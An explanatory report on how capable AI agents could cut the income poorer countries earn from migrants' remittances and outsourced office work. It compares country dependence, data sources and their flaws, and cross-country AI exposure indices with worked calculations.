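# How AI Threatens Economies That Depend on Remittances and Outsourcing

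## How poorer countries earn income from work done for richer ones

Many poorer countries earn a large part of their foreign income by selling labour to richer ones. Some workers move to a richer country (the host country) for a job and send part of their pay to relatives in the home country. Economists call this money remittances. Other workers stay at home and serve foreign clients, for example by answering calls for an American bank or keeping the books of a British retailer. A company outsources work when it pays another firm to do it. It offshores work when it has the work done in another country, whether by a contractor or by its own branch. Business process outsourcing (BPO) means contracting out routine work such as customer service, bookkeeping and claims handling.

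Advanced AI could reduce the demand for both migrant and outsourced workers, and many people live on what those workers earn. Migrants sent $728.6 billion to low- and middle-income countries in 2025, according to Global Issues' *Money sent home by migrants nearly doubles in a decade* (2026), which summarizes a report by the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD). Some 220 million people send this money to support about 1.1 billion relatives.

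### Following a dollar

A building contractor in Texas pays a roofer, whose family lives in Honduras, in dollars. After taxes, rent and food, the roofer sends home some of what is left, typically $300 to $400 at a time, nine or ten times a year. The transfer company charges on average about 4.6 per cent for a digital transfer and 7.3 per cent for a non-digital one, by IFAD's figures, so 93 to 95 cents of each dollar sent reach Honduras. *Sending Money Home* (Theodossiadis, Hassanali and Norrlid, 2026), a brief for the Swedish aid agency Sida, points out that part of this cost is an open fee and the rest is a margin on the exchange rate, which the sender may never notice. The United States has also taxed remittances at 1 per cent since January 2026. *Developments in global remittance flows and implications for sustainable development* (Huang, 2025) cites a preliminary estimate that the tax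 could cut flows out of the country by about 1.6 per cent.

The family in Honduras usually wants lempiras, so a bank keeps the dollars and sells them to an importer or to the central bank. About three quarters of remittances worldwide go on immediate needs such as food, shelter and utilities, and the rest goes on things like health care, schooling, housing and small businesses. The grocer who takes the family's lempiras uses them to pay staff and restock the shelves. Some of that stock is imported, and the wholesaler has to buy dollars from the bank to pay for it. The Honduran government gets little or nothing from the roofer's wages, but it collects sales tax and import duty on what the family buys.

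Now let the same dollar come from a Texas insurer that pays a call centre in Manila. This time it goes to a company. The company changes part of the dollar into pesos for wages, rent and electricity, sends part of it abroad again for software licences, and keeps a profit, which may also leave the country if the owners are foreign. It withholds income tax and social contributions before the employee sees any money. From there on the two routes look much alike: a household, a shop, a sales tax. But on the second route the state takes its share earlier, and landlords and power companies depend on the dollar as well as families. (A freelancer who finds clients through an online platform is somewhere in between. The money comes straight to the worker, less the platform's fee, and the tax office may never hear of it.)

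### Paying for imports

Both dollars end up in the current account, the record of a country's income from, and payments to, the rest of the world. In simplified form:

current account = (exports − imports) + net earnings from abroad + net transfers

In a country's current account, a call centre's bill to a foreign client counts as an export of services, and the money a roofer working abroad sends home counts as a transfer. The wages of people who work abroad for less than a year count as earnings, though headline remittance totals usually include them.

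A country that spends more abroad than it receives from abroad has to cover the difference by borrowing, selling assets to foreigners or drawing down its reserves of foreign currency. For example, a country that imports $40 billion of goods and services a year, exports $18 billion of goods and $6 billion of office services, and receives $12 billion in remittances has a deficit of $4 billion, which foreign investors might well cover. If office services exports and remittances both fell by a third, the deficit would be $10 billion. The country would need to find another $6 billion of finance every year or import less, and a good part of what such countries import is fuel, food and medicine.

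IFAD counts nine countries in which remittances exceed all exports of goods and services, according to 金融界's *2025年流向中低收入国家移民汇款达7286亿美元，国际农业发展基金报告披露* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the IFAD report.

A long inflow of remittances can also weaken a country's other sources of income. Theodossiadis and colleagues describe Dutch disease: a large supply of foreign currency pushes up the real exchange rate, which makes the country's other exports less competitive. Those exports include call-centre services, so in a country that earns from both remittances and outsourcing, strong remittances may make office workers somewhat more expensive for foreign clients. The same brief cites two IMF papers which found that remittances add little to long-run growth, though they lower country risk and make debt easier to sustain.

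### Remittances next to aid and foreign investment

Sources disagree about whether remittances are the largest flow of outside money into poorer countries, mostly because they count different countries. The *World Investment Report 2026*, from the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, ranks foreign direct investment first. This is money that companies spend on building or buying businesses abroad, and UNCTAD estimates that it made up about half of developing economies' external finance in 2025. But UNCTAD's $901 billion for "developing economies" includes Hong Kong, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which are rich and together receive more than a third of it. UNCTAD's breakdown by income gives low- and middle-income countries about $505 billion, well below IFAD's figure of $728.6 billion for remittances.

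Aid is much smaller. The main donor countries gave $174.3 billion in 2025, down 23.1 per cent in real terms, the largest annual drop on record (OECD, 2026). The OECD expects a further fall of 5.8 per cent in 2026. Some aid never leaves the donor countries because it is spent on refugees there.

Pedro de Vasconcelos, lead author of the IFAD report, makes a stronger claim in allAfrica's *Outpacing Foreign Aid, Migrant Remittances Are a Lifeline* (2026), that migrants send more than aid and foreign direct investment combined. This is correct for 2025, when the two flows totaled $679 billion ($505 billion plus $174 billion). It is less certain for 2024, when the same two series add up to about $717 billion, while the World Bank's *Cutting the cost of sending money home* puts remittances to low- and middle-income countries at $653 billion. Huang also puts remittances ahead in 2024, but uses a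 higher estimate of remittances and a World Bank series for investment that runs lower than UNCTAD's. Remittances clearly exceed either flow alone, but whether they exceed both combined depends on the data used, and the collapse in aid contributed a good deal to their lead in 2025.

Foreign direct investment is also less evenly spread than remittances, with five countries taking about 40 per cent of what went to developing economies in 2023, according to a Federal Reserve (2025) note. In El Salvador, Honduras, Nepal and Lebanon, remittances came to more than 20 per cent of GDP that year and foreign direct investment to less than 4 per cent. But remittances go directly to households, while foreign investment can create jobs, bring in technology and build the capacity for later growth, as the World Bank notes in a blog post on its poorest borrowers. De Vasconcelos himself says that family money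 "cannot substitute" for public investment.

Remittances are also unusually steady. *How remittances promote consumption stability* (World Economic Forum, 2015) summarises a study of sudden stops, episodes in which foreign lenders and investors abruptly hold back their money. In the first year of such an episode, capital inflows to emerging markets fell by about 25 per cent on average, while remittances rose by 7 per cent. In almost four fifths of the countries in the sample, remittances had no significant relation to the home economy's booms and slumps. This makes sense, because a crisis at home does not affect the roofer's job in Texas and gives the family more reason to ask for help.

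Remittances can weaken when the crisis is in the host country, and AI would be a crisis of that kind. Remittances to Samoa stagnated in early 2025 as demand for labour eased in Australia and New Zealand, Huang reports, and those to Mexico were 11 per cent lower in the second quarter of 2025 than a year before, as fewer migrants arrived and existing ones sent less. Transfers to Guatemala and Honduras grew strongly over the same period, partly because migrants who feared deportation from the United States were moving their savings home. These transfers of savings probably inflated the record totals for 2025. The Inter-American Development Bank expects slower growth in 2026 as the exceptional conditions fade, and in *Remittances Latin America and Caribbean ease after 2025 surge* (2026) it ties the outlook largely to migrants' participation in the US labour market and to exchange rates.

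Service exports lack even the first kind of protection, because clients have no family ties to the workers they pay. An insurer that uses a call center in Manila can stop paying for it when it finds a cheaper way to handle its calls.

### One wage gap, two kinds of threat

Both routes exist because the same work pays very different wages in different places. *The Place Premium* (Clemens et al., 2008) estimates what workers from 42 developing countries would earn doing the same work in the United States. A Nigerian man earns about eight times as much there as he would in Nigeria. In figures relayed by the Marron Institute at New York University, which are now well out of date, a McDonald's crew member earned $7.22 an hour in the United States and 46 cents in India. Big Macs were cheaper in India, but an hour's wages still bought only a third of one there, compared with 2.4 in the United States.

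The pay gap between countries had not closed even for work that can be delivered online when Clemens compared software workers in India and the United States who belonged to the same team. They made the same product with the same technology, and chance had decided which of them got into the United States, so there was no reason to think the ones who moved were better programmers. Technology, skill and the ease of trading the product together explained much less than half of the difference in pay. Location itself may account for much of the rest, for reasons economists do not understand well.

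Migrants keep a large part of the wage gap between rich and poor countries as higher pay, whereas with offshore work the client keeps much of it as savings. Cheap software therefore affects the two kinds of worker differently. Suppose an hour of bookkeeping costs $30 in Chicago and $10 in Manila, including the expense of managing people at a distance. The client saves $20 an hour by hiring in Manila. If software can do the same work for $3, the client no longer has a reason to hire there, even though the wage gap is unchanged. Low pay gives offshore workers some protection, because software has to cost less than $10 to undercut them but only less than $30 to undercut workers in Chicago. That protection is weak if software prices keep falling, and offshored tasks tend to be ones already written down as procedures and done on a screen, which makes them easier to automate.

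Software cannot install a roof, but the roofer could still lose work if robots learn to do it. Texans could also order fewer roofs if AI cuts the pay of the office workers who buy them. But AI may also help the roofer for a while, because data centres need construction workers. UNCTAD finds that data centres drove much of the growth in the value of investment projects in 2025.

Many migrants do office work. Huang attributes part of the recent growth in remittances to India to the rising share of Indian migrants in technology, finance, health care and similar fields, and software competes with some of them as directly as it does with call centre workers. Huang expects remittances to grow more slowly in countries that send clerical and routine industrial workers abroad, and countries that send care and technology workers to do better, with the overall effect "highly uncertain". This view relies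 on a forecast that AI and information processing will create 11 million jobs and displace 9 million between 2025 and 2030. The forecast dates from 2025, and the part about technology workers in particular looks less reliable now.

### From exposed work to lost jobs

The threat to this income comes from capable AI agents, programs that take a goal and work through the steps on their own with ordinary computer tools. In late 2026, the best of them often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and they can work in large teams. Much of the work that business process outsourcing (BPO) firms sell, such as reading documents, looking up accounts, filling in forms and writing to customers, requires the same abilities. Agents still make mistakes, and the methods for monitoring them are imperfect, so a bank may want a person to check the work even where an agent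 could do all of it.

Exposure, adoption and displacement are easily confused. Suppose an American insurer pays a firm in Manila for the work of 100 claims clerks, who spend 60 per cent of their hours on tasks that AI could perform or speed up. That 60 per cent is the clerks' exposure, whether or not anyone buys the software. Adoption begins when the firm uses an AI system on real claims. Displacement is a fall in the demand for clerks, which adoption doesn't necessarily cause. If the system halves the time each claim takes, the firm needs only 50 clerks to handle the same number of claims, but it still needs all 100 if the insurer sends twice as many.

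AI can also displace workers in Manila without any firm there adopting it. The insurer may install the system at its own head office and let the contract lapse. The Philippines then loses fifty or a hundred jobs, and a survey of AI use among Philippine firms would not detect the cause.

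## Which economies depend most on this income

The harm to a country from large job losses would depend mainly on how much of its income comes from migrants and foreign clients, and on whether that income comes from one place or many.

The table ranks sixteen countries by remittances as a share of GDP. Fourteen of the shares are 2025 figures from Lumistats' *Remittances Received by Country*, which republishes World Bank data. Nicaragua's is IFAD's figure for 2025, reported by Global Issues, and Lebanon's is a World Bank estimate for 2024, reported in FIPI's *Policy and Economic Report* (2024), an Indian petroleum industry bulletin. The last column covers computer services and "other business services", the two categories in trade statistics that include most offshored office work. It gives rough bands based on estimates, not official statistics, because countries record this trade much less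 consistently than they record remittances.

| Country | Remittances, % of GDP | Main host | Exports of business and computer services, % of GDP (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tajikistan | 57.7 | Russia | under 2 |
| Nepal | 32.3 | Gulf states | under 2 |
| Honduras | 30.1 | United States | under 2 |
| El Salvador | 27.5 | United States | about 2 |
| Nicaragua | 27 | United States | under 2 |
| Lebanon | 27 (2024) | no single host | no reliable figure |
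| Guatemala | 20.8 | United States | under 2 |
| Jamaica | 16.3 | United States | 2 to 5 |
| Egypt | 11.4 | Saudi Arabia | under 2 |
| Pakistan | 9.9 | Saudi Arabia | under 2 |
| Philippines | 8.5 | United States | over 5 |
| Sri Lanka | 7.6 | Gulf states | under 2 |
| Bangladesh | 7.4 | Gulf states | under 2 |
| India | 3.8 | United States | over 5 |
| Kenya | 3.8 | United States | under 2 |
| Mexico | 3.6 | United States | under 2 |

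The countries at the top of the table export very little office work, which takes more to set up than sending workers abroad. A Tajik builder needs a way to reach Russia and a job there, whereas a call centre needs steady power, good phone and internet connections, and a few thousand people who speak the client's language well.

Some small countries outside the table also belong near the top. Remittances came to 39.3 per cent of GDP in Tonga, 23.8 per cent in the Gambia, 22.4 per cent in Samoa and 20.8 per cent in Lesotho. Others, such as Haiti and Kyrgyzstan, receive large remittances but are missing from Lumistats' list for 2025. That list has sixteen countries above 10 per cent of GDP, while IFAD counts 23, according to 金融界.

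### Why India leads one ranking and Tajikistan the other

The order is completely different when countries are ranked by dollars received. In the World Bank estimates for 2024 that FIPI relays, India comes first with $129 billion, followed by Mexico with $68 billion, China with $48 billion, the Philippines with $40 billion and Pakistan with $33 billion. India received more in 2024 than all of Africa did in 2025, which IFAD puts at $124.2 billion. China's remittances equal about 0.2 per cent of its GDP.

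The size of the population explains most of the difference. A country's total is the number of its migrants times what each sends home, so large countries tend to come first. Dividing by GDP takes the population out again:

remittances / GDP = (migrants / population) × (money sent per migrant / GDP per person)

IFAD counted $728.6 billion in remittances in 2025, sent by 220 million people to 1.1 billion relatives, according to its press release in allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026). That is an average of about $3,300 a year per sender and $660 per relative.

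A country can receive more in remittances than another and still depend on them less. In a hypothetical example, two countries each have a GDP of $3,000 per person, and each of their emigrants sends home $3,300 a year. The larger country has a billion residents and 15 million emigrants, so it receives about $50 billion, or 1.65 per cent of its GDP. The smaller country has 10 million residents and 1.5 million emigrants, so it receives about $5 billion, or 16.5 per cent of its GDP.

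Remittances as a share of GDP are the better guide to a national economy's vulnerability. If remittances fell by a third, Tajikistan would lose income worth about 19 per cent of its GDP, Honduras 10 per cent and India 1.3 per cent. India could probably cover its loss by borrowing or drawing on its reserves, but Honduras could not do so for long.

Dollars matter more to anyone who wants to make good the loss. A third of India's remittances is $43 billion, more than the Philippines receives in total, so an international fund that compensated every family equally would spend much of its money in a few large countries that could cope without it. (A national average also hides places inside those countries. The Indian state of Kerala has sent workers to the Gulf for decades and depends on their money far more than India does.)

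Remittances are not part of GDP, which measures what people produce inside a country. Tajikistan's figure of 57.7 per cent means that for every $100 produced there, migrants send another $57.70 from abroad, which is about 37 per cent of the combined $157.70. The ratio of remittances to GDP can also rise when GDP falls. Lebanon's economy shrank by more than half in dollar terms after its banks collapsed in 2019, and this alone would have more than doubled the ratio.

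Total remittances rose by 94 per cent between 2016 and 2025, while the number of migrants from low- and middle-income countries rose by 28 per cent, Global Issues reports. The average migrant therefore sends about 50 per cent more than in 2016, before adjusting for inflation. Some economies have quickly become more dependent on this income. In Nicaragua, remittances rose from 15 per cent of GDP in 2021 to 27 per cent in 2024, according to the World Bank series in Knoema's *Personal remittances received percent of GDP*.

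### Countries that rely on one host

Tajikistan is the extreme case. Most of its remittances come from Russia, where about 400,000 Tajiks have settled and hundreds of thousands more work for part of the year, according to Marginal Revolution's *Tajikistan fact of the day* (2026). Remittances fell from 44 per cent of Tajik GDP in 2013 to 27 per cent in 2015, by Knoema's figures. Between those years, oil prices fell, Western governments imposed sanctions on Russia, and the rouble lost about half its value against the dollar. Tajiks in Russia earn roubles, so their pay bought far fewer dollars even if they kept their jobs. Remittances were 50 per cent of GDP in 2022, 38 per cent in 2023 and 48 per cent in 2024.

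Honduras, El Salvador, Guatemala, Nicaragua, Jamaica and Mexico all depend on the United States in much the same way, though this matters less for Mexico because its economy is large. A weak US labour market, a new tax or a wave of deportations affects all of them at once.

South Asia's position is harder to judge. The region received $243.2 billion in 2025, a third of IFAD's world total, and much of it came from the Gulf. The six Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) states, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, sent out a record $161 billion that year, 13.6 per cent more than in 2024, according to Pereira's *GCC remittances hit record $161 billion in 2025, highest globally*. The bloc's statistical office attributes this to demand for foreign workers in construction, services and manufacturing. A long slump in energy prices would probably squeeze construction budgets in all six countries,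 because their governments still depend largely on oil and gas. A Nepali or Sri Lankan family with relatives in three of them may therefore be less protected than it looks.

AI makes this kind of protection weaker still. Having migrants in the United States, Britain and Singapore helps a country if one of those governments deports people or one of those currencies falls, but it helps much less against a technology that employers in all three can buy at the same time. A spread of occupations would help. Tajikistan relies on a single host country, but many of its migrants there work on building sites, so for the moment it may be in a better position than a country with programmers in ten rich cities.

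In 2021 low-income countries received more remittances from other low- and middle-income countries than from high-income ones, according to the World Bank's *Bilateral Remittance Matrix (new)*. In sub-Saharan Africa, 37 per cent of remittances came from within the region. Lesotho, for example, depends mostly on jobs in South Africa. Employers in middle-income countries pay lower wages, so they have less to gain from replacing workers with machines. This probably delays the effect on migrants' families but does not remove it, since the host countries also sell to richer ones.

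### Countries that depend on both routes

The Philippines is the clearest case of a country that depends on both remittances and foreign clients. Remittances are equal to 8.5 per cent of GDP, and exports of business and computer services are equal to more than 5 per cent. Jamaica has a similar mix, with a larger share from remittances and a smaller share from call centres. El Salvador receives very large remittances and has a small outsourcing industry. India earns more from foreign clients than from remittances.

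The United States is the main source of remittances for all four countries. American companies are also the main buyers of office services from India, the Philippines and Jamaica, and they account for more than half of India's software exports. A single company's decision can therefore reduce both kinds of income. A hospital group in New Jersey that automates its billing may cancel a contract in Manila and also lay off a Filipino clerk in Newark who sends money home for a niece's school fees.

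Still, a country that depends on both remittances and service exports is not necessarily more vulnerable than one that depends on remittances alone. If both kinds of income fell by a fifth, the Philippines would lose somewhat under 3 per cent of GDP, assuming its service exports are near the bottom of the band in the table, while Honduras would lose about 6 per cent from remittances alone. The two are unlikely to fall equally, though, because AI agents can already do much of the office work but very little of the nursing or seafaring that many Filipinos do abroad. Remittances could well be the steadier source of income for the Philippines, and could help support the families of laid-off office workers who have a relative overseas.

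Few developing countries sell enough office work abroad to be vulnerable to losing that income. UNCTAD's *Digital economy and technology* estimates that developing economies exported about $1.3 trillion of digitally deliverable services in 2025. This is well above the total for remittances, but the two are not really comparable, because "digitally deliverable" covers anything a supplier could send over a network, including banking, insurance and licences for intellectual property. Only part of it is outsourced office work. A few successful exporters also account for much of the total, and UNCTAD finds that the gap between them and the rest has widened. Such services make up 56 per cent of all services exports worldwide but only 15 per cent in the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest and most fragile economies. Those countries have little outsourcing income to lose,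 but they may lose the chance to build it up, a risk that measures of current dependence don't capture.

Reliance on one client country for outsourcing is harder to measure than reliance on one host country for remittances. Few developing countries publish their services exports by destination, and a contract may list the wrong destination. If a Manila firm answers calls from customers in Ohio but invoices the client's subsidiary in Singapore, the payment looks like a sale to Singapore.

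### How economists estimate who sends money to whom

For remittances, the "main host" is often a model estimate. Central banks know fairly well how much money enters their country but much less about where it came from. Economists fill the gap with a bilateral remittance matrix, a table of estimated flows from each host country to each home country. Most researchers have used the version the World Bank published for 2021, which applies a method that Dilip Ratha and William Shaw described in 2007.

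The method starts from the total that a home country reports and divides it among the hosts. Each host's portion depends on how many of the country's migrants live there and on how much the model expects each of them to send:

host's portion = (migrants in host × expected amount per migrant) / (the same product, added up over all hosts)

The amount each migrant is expected to send depends on income per person in the host and home countries, adjusted for local prices. Suppose a country receives $10 billion and has a million migrants in each of two host countries. If migrants in the richer host are expected to send three times as much as those in the other, the model's estimates are $7.5 billion from the richer host and $2.5 billion from the other, although nobody has observed either amount.

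The model uses average incomes, so it assumes that all Indians in a given country send home the same amount. This probably distorts its estimates for India in particular. Indians earn well above the average income in the United States but below it in the Gulf, where oil wealth raises the average and goes mostly to citizens. The model therefore probably overestimates how much of India's remittances come from the Gulf and underestimates how much come from the United States. It estimates that India received $20 billion from the United Arab Emirates and $13 billion from Saudi Arabia in 2021. (The World Bank's post gives the flow from the United States as $6 billion but lists it above Saudi Arabia's $13 billion, so the figure is probably missing a digit.) India's central bank surveyed the banks and companies that handle the transfers and found that the United States was the largest source in 2023–24,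 followed by the Emirates.

If a large part of India's remittances comes from American software companies and hospitals, some of that income depends on the kind of work that AI agents already do well. The remittances would be fairly safe from AI for now if most of them came from Gulf building sites.

The 2021 matrix is also out of date. The Migration Policy Institute's online tool, *Bilateral Remittance Flows*, still draws on it, and the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, had to use it to estimate what the new US tax would cost each home country. The center raised the 2021 estimates by 14.1 per cent to match the growth in global remittances between 2021 and 2024. This assumes that every flow grew at the same pace, but growth varied widely. Nicaragua's remittances almost doubled as a share of GDP in those three years, so the adjusted matrix must have understated what the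 tax would cost Nicaraguan families.

The same think tank published an updated global matrix on 12 October 2026. *The Geography of Remittances* (Clemens 2026) argues that information about remittances has worsened in recent years even as the flows have become more important, and that better data are a public good. The main change from the World Bank matrix is that analysts no longer have to apply estimates from 2021 to the present. This should matter most for countries whose migration has shifted quickly since then, such as Nicaragua. However, the update cannot make up for unrecorded transfers, which are the source of many of the weaknesses in the data.

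### Weaknesses in the data

Many migrants carry cash home in person or use informal brokers. In hawala, a common arrangement, a broker in the host country takes the money and a partner in the home country pays the family, with no bank transfer between them. Official figures miss much of this money, so they understate how much some countries depend on migrants. They can also show growth that did not happen. When a government holds its currency at an artificially high rate, migrants get more for their dollars on the black market, and they return to the banks once the government lets the currency fall. Egypt let its pound fall in March 2024, and recorded remittances jumped. Egypt has since overtaken Nigeria as Africa's largest recipient, but part of that rise is probably money that migrants were already sending informally.

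Other errors come from how banks route transfers. A transfer from Kuwait to Manila may pass through a bank in New York, and Philippine records may show it as coming from the United States. Statisticians sometimes count trade or tourism payments as remittances, or remittances as trade or tourism payments. The World Bank assumes in its matrix that no money flows between a few pairs of hostile neighbours, including India and Pakistan.

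Sources disagree about which sender is largest, which shows how much these problems can matter. The World Bank's matrix puts 2021 outflows at $200 billion from the United States and $134 billion from the Gulf states. The figures Pereira reports for 2025 reverse the order, with $161 billion from the Gulf and $107 billion from the United States. American outflows did not collapse in between. Latin America and the Caribbean alone received $168.6 billion in 2025 by IFAD's count, or $173.7 billion by the IDB's, and the United States is the region's dominant source. Three quarters of the lower figure would be $126 billion, which is more than the $107 billion reported for all US outflows. The gap probably arises because the United States estimates what its immigrants send, largely from household data, while the World Bank starts from what receiving countries report, and neither sending nor receiving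 countries have a full count.

The World Bank's series on remittances as a share of GDP also has gaps. Our World in Data's *Remittances* explains that when a country has not reported for a given year, statisticians may fill the gap with the last known value or a later one. Some figures labelled 2025 may therefore be from earlier years.

Remittance totals include the wages of short-term migrants and cross-border commuters, even the part they spend in the host country. This is why Luxembourg, one of the richest countries in the world, has a higher share (2.7 per cent) than Ghana (2.1 per cent). The official definition also covers residents who work at home for a foreign employer. If a London company with no Kenyan branch employs a programmer in Nairobi, the programmer's salary counts as a remittance, whereas freelance fees for the same work would count as a service export. Some of the remote-work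 income that AI puts at risk is therefore recorded as remittances, although nobody has migrated.

Outsourcing figures tend to err in the other direction and overstate dependence. Industry associations usually report revenue, but GDP counts only value added, which is a firm's revenue minus the cost of what it buys from other firms. Dividing an industry's revenue by GDP therefore makes its share of the economy look too large.

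A call-centre firm might earn $100 million from foreign clients and spend $15 million on foreign software and equipment, $20 million on local rent and power, and $50 million on wages. Of the remaining $15 million in profit, $10 million goes to foreign owners. If the firm lost those clients, the industry's revenue would fall by $100 million, but the country would lose only about $75 million in wages, rent, power payments and profit kept at home. The loss would be smaller if the landlords found other tenants or the staff found other work. By contrast, a $100 million fall in remittances would reduce the money families have to spend by nearly the full amount.

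## How exposure to AI is measured across countries

Two countries can depend equally on foreign earnings but face quite different risks from AI because their people do different work. To compare countries, economists score each occupation's tasks for exposure to AI, average the scores within each occupation, and weight the occupations by how many people work in them.

### From tasks to a national score

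The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, publishes one widely used set of exposure scores. In *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) started from Poland's official list of occupations, which contains 29,753 tasks. They asked 1,640 people working in Poland how far generative AI could automate tasks from their own line of work, and collected ratings for 2,861 tasks. Experts then reviewed a large sample of the ratings and revised many of them. Finally, an AI model used these judgments to predict scores for the tasks in the international classification of occupations.

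An occupation's score, from 0 to 1, is the unweighted average of its tasks' scores. Data entry clerks score highest, at 0.70. Call-centre staff who answer enquiries score 0.58, applications programmers 0.57, lorry drivers 0.24, roofers 0.13 and building labourers 0.09. The researchers had no data on how long each task takes, so a task done once a month counts as much as one that fills the day. A score of 0.58 therefore does not mean that AI could take over 58 per cent of a worker's hours.

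Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, combined these scores with employment statistics for 141 countries. Their formula is

nᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ eⱼ / Σⱼ cᵢⱼ

where cᵢⱼ is the number of people in country i who work in occupation j, eⱼ is the occupation's score, and nᵢ is the country's exposure. Take an invented country with a million workers in three occupations, using the ILO's scores:

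| Occupation | Workers | Score | Workers × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsistence crop farmers | 700,000 | 0.13 | 91,000 |
| Building labourers | 250,000 | 0.09 | 22,500 |
| Call-centre clerks | 50,000 | 0.58 | 29,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 142,500 |

The country's exposure is 142,500 / 1,000,000, or about 0.14.

### Why farming countries score low

Burundi has the lowest exposure score of the 141 countries, 0.144. Luxembourg has the highest, 0.37, with Singapore close behind. Luxembourg has an unusually large finance industry, and professionals and associate professionals in business and administration account for 39 per cent of its score. In Burundi, only 3 per cent of workers have white-collar jobs. Subsistence farmers, fishers and gatherers account for 69 per cent of its score because there are so many of them. The index largely measures the share of workers in white-collar jobs,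 which explains 91 per cent of the variation in exposure across countries.

Luxembourg's published exposure score is 2.6 times Burundi's, but this ratio understates the difference in exposure. A country made up entirely of subsistence farmers would still score about 0.125, even though Gmyrek and colleagues classify such farmers as "not exposed". Luxembourg's score exceeds 0.125 by more than ten times as much as Burundi's does.

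### What a national average hides

India scores 0.217, slightly below Tajikistan (0.222) and Pakistan (0.225), although India is one of the world's largest exporters of office work and Tajikistan exports almost none. The Philippines scores 0.252, just below Somalia.

If the invented country's 50,000 clerks were farmers, the country would score 0.12, so the call-centre industry adds only about 0.02. If AI improved until it could do nearly all of a clerk's work, and the clerk's score rose from 0.58 to 0.90, the national score would rise by only 0.016. But suppose the clerks earn half of the country's export revenue and crops earn the other half. Weighted by export revenue instead of employment, exposure is 0.5 × 0.58 + 0.5 × 0.13 = 0.355, close to Luxembourg's score.

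Weighting exposure by pay would partly correct for the limits of counting workers. White-collar workers make up 14 per cent of employment in India but earn 30 per cent of all wages, according to Murugan and colleagues. However, wages do not show which workers bring in foreign currency.

The employment statistics make the measure less precise still, because they divide workers into only 40 broad groups of occupations. Murugan and colleagues therefore averaged the ILO scores within each group. Call-centre staff who answer enquiries share a group with hotel receptionists, bookmakers and debt collectors, which averages about 0.52. Staff who sell by phone score 0.61, one of the highest scores in the ILO index. But their group also includes shop assistants, market traders and petrol station attendants, and it averages about 0.36, so a telemarketer in Manila adds no more to the Philippine score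 than a shop assistant does.

The average also combines men and women, whose exposure often differs. Women are more exposed in 126 of the 138 countries with usable data. In the Philippines, women score 0.296 and men 0.221, because more women do clerical, sales and professional work. Men are more exposed in India and Pakistan, where more of the women who work are in farming and household businesses.

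Scores for individual occupations are more useful than the national score for judging the risk to a country's outsourcing industry, because they at least show that the work the industry sells is near the top of the exposure scale.

### The adjustment for remittances

Murugan and colleagues also try to measure the exposure that reaches a country through its migrants. They reason that when families live on wages earned abroad, changes in the labour market there will affect their home country too. Their adjustment raises Tajikistan's score from 0.222, in the lowest quarter of countries, to 0.300, at about the 75th percentile. Of the 19 countries where remittances exceed 10 per cent of GDP, 18 move up.

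The paper lists the data behind the adjustment but gives no formula, so readers have to work it out from the results. In the World Bank's 2021 matrix, Russia accounts for 79 per cent of Tajikistan's remittances, and Russia scores 0.298. Germany, another host, scores 0.333. If the hosts other than Russia average about 0.31, the average for all hosts is

0.79 × 0.298 + 0.21 × 0.31 ≈ 0.300

This matches the published figure, so the adjusted score appears to be the average exposure of the countries that the money comes from, with no weight on work done in Tajikistan.

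A measure of the whole country's exposure should include both. Remittances were 47.9 per cent of Tajik GDP in the data that Murugan and colleagues used, and with that as the weight the result is

0.521 × 0.222 + 0.479 × 0.300 ≈ 0.26

Even this gives remittances somewhat too much weight, because GDP does not include them. They make up 47.9 / 147.9, or 32 per cent, of the combined total, which lowers the score to 0.25. Tajikistan would be near the middle of the 141 countries on either calculation.

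Eighteen of the 19 countries move up whichever formula is used, because every formula raises a country's score when the countries hosting its migrants score higher than it does. Migrants mostly go to richer countries, which have more office work and therefore higher scores, so a rise is close to automatic.

The index has no score for South Africa, Saudi Arabia or any other Gulf state except the United Arab Emirates. Because the researchers chose not to estimate missing scores, the adjustment is based on little data for Nepal, whose migrants work largely in the Gulf, and for Lesotho, whose migrants work mostly in South Africa.

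### Migrants and the average worker

The adjustment assumes that migrants are as exposed as the average worker in the host country. For Tajiks in Russia this is doubtful, since many of them work on building sites. Suppose that half are building labourers (0.09), a fifth drive lorries (0.24), a fifth clean offices and hotels (0.12) and a tenth are shop assistants (0.38). Their average exposure is then

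0.5 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.38 = 0.155

This is about half of Russia's score and well below Tajikistan's 0.222. Remittances make up 32 per cent of combined income, so counting migrants would lower Tajikistan's exposure to 0.20. The mix of jobs is invented, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. The adjustment would raise Tajikistan's score only if its migrants averaged more than 0.222, and even a workforce made up entirely of lorry drivers would barely exceed that.

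The assumption can also understate risk, as it does for the money that programmers send home. An Indian programmer in the United States scores 0.57, while the average American worker scores 0.323.

The host's average can still be useful because it may reflect a risk to demand for migrants' work, whatever their own tasks are. A Tajik builder in Russia, like the roofer in Texas, could lose work if AI cuts the pay of local office workers. But AI could also make those office workers more productive and better paid, and they would then buy more flats. The adjusted score is a reasonable guide to which home countries should watch a host's labour market closely, but it does not predict whether migrants will send less money.

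The ILO scores also cover only generative AI, such as chatbots, image generators and the agents built on them. The low score for building labourers therefore does not measure the risk that robots will take over their work.

### The same job title in a poorer country

Standard exposure indexes give an accounts clerk the same score in Luxembourg and Burundi, on the assumption that the job involves the same tasks in both countries. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) tested this assumption with skills surveys in *Disruption without Dividend*. They found that workers in developing countries do far fewer non-routine analytical tasks, the kind that generative AI mainly targets, even in occupations with high exposure scores. Standard scores therefore overstate exposure in poorer countries.

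*Workers' exposure to AI across development stages* (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, 2025) reached a similar result with a measure that allows tasks to differ between countries. The measure covers 108 countries and about 89 per cent of the world's workers. Exposure is about 0.8 standard deviations lower in low-income countries than in high-income ones, using the standard deviation among American workers. Most of the gap comes from differences within occupations.

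The adjustment for local tasks probably does not apply to export work. A bookkeeper in Manila who serves a retailer in Ohio has to use the retailer's software and procedures, so her tasks are much closer to an Ohio bookkeeper's than to those of someone who keeps a paper ledger for a Philippine village shop. If so, the adjustment makes the national average more accurate but moves it even further from the export industry's exposure.

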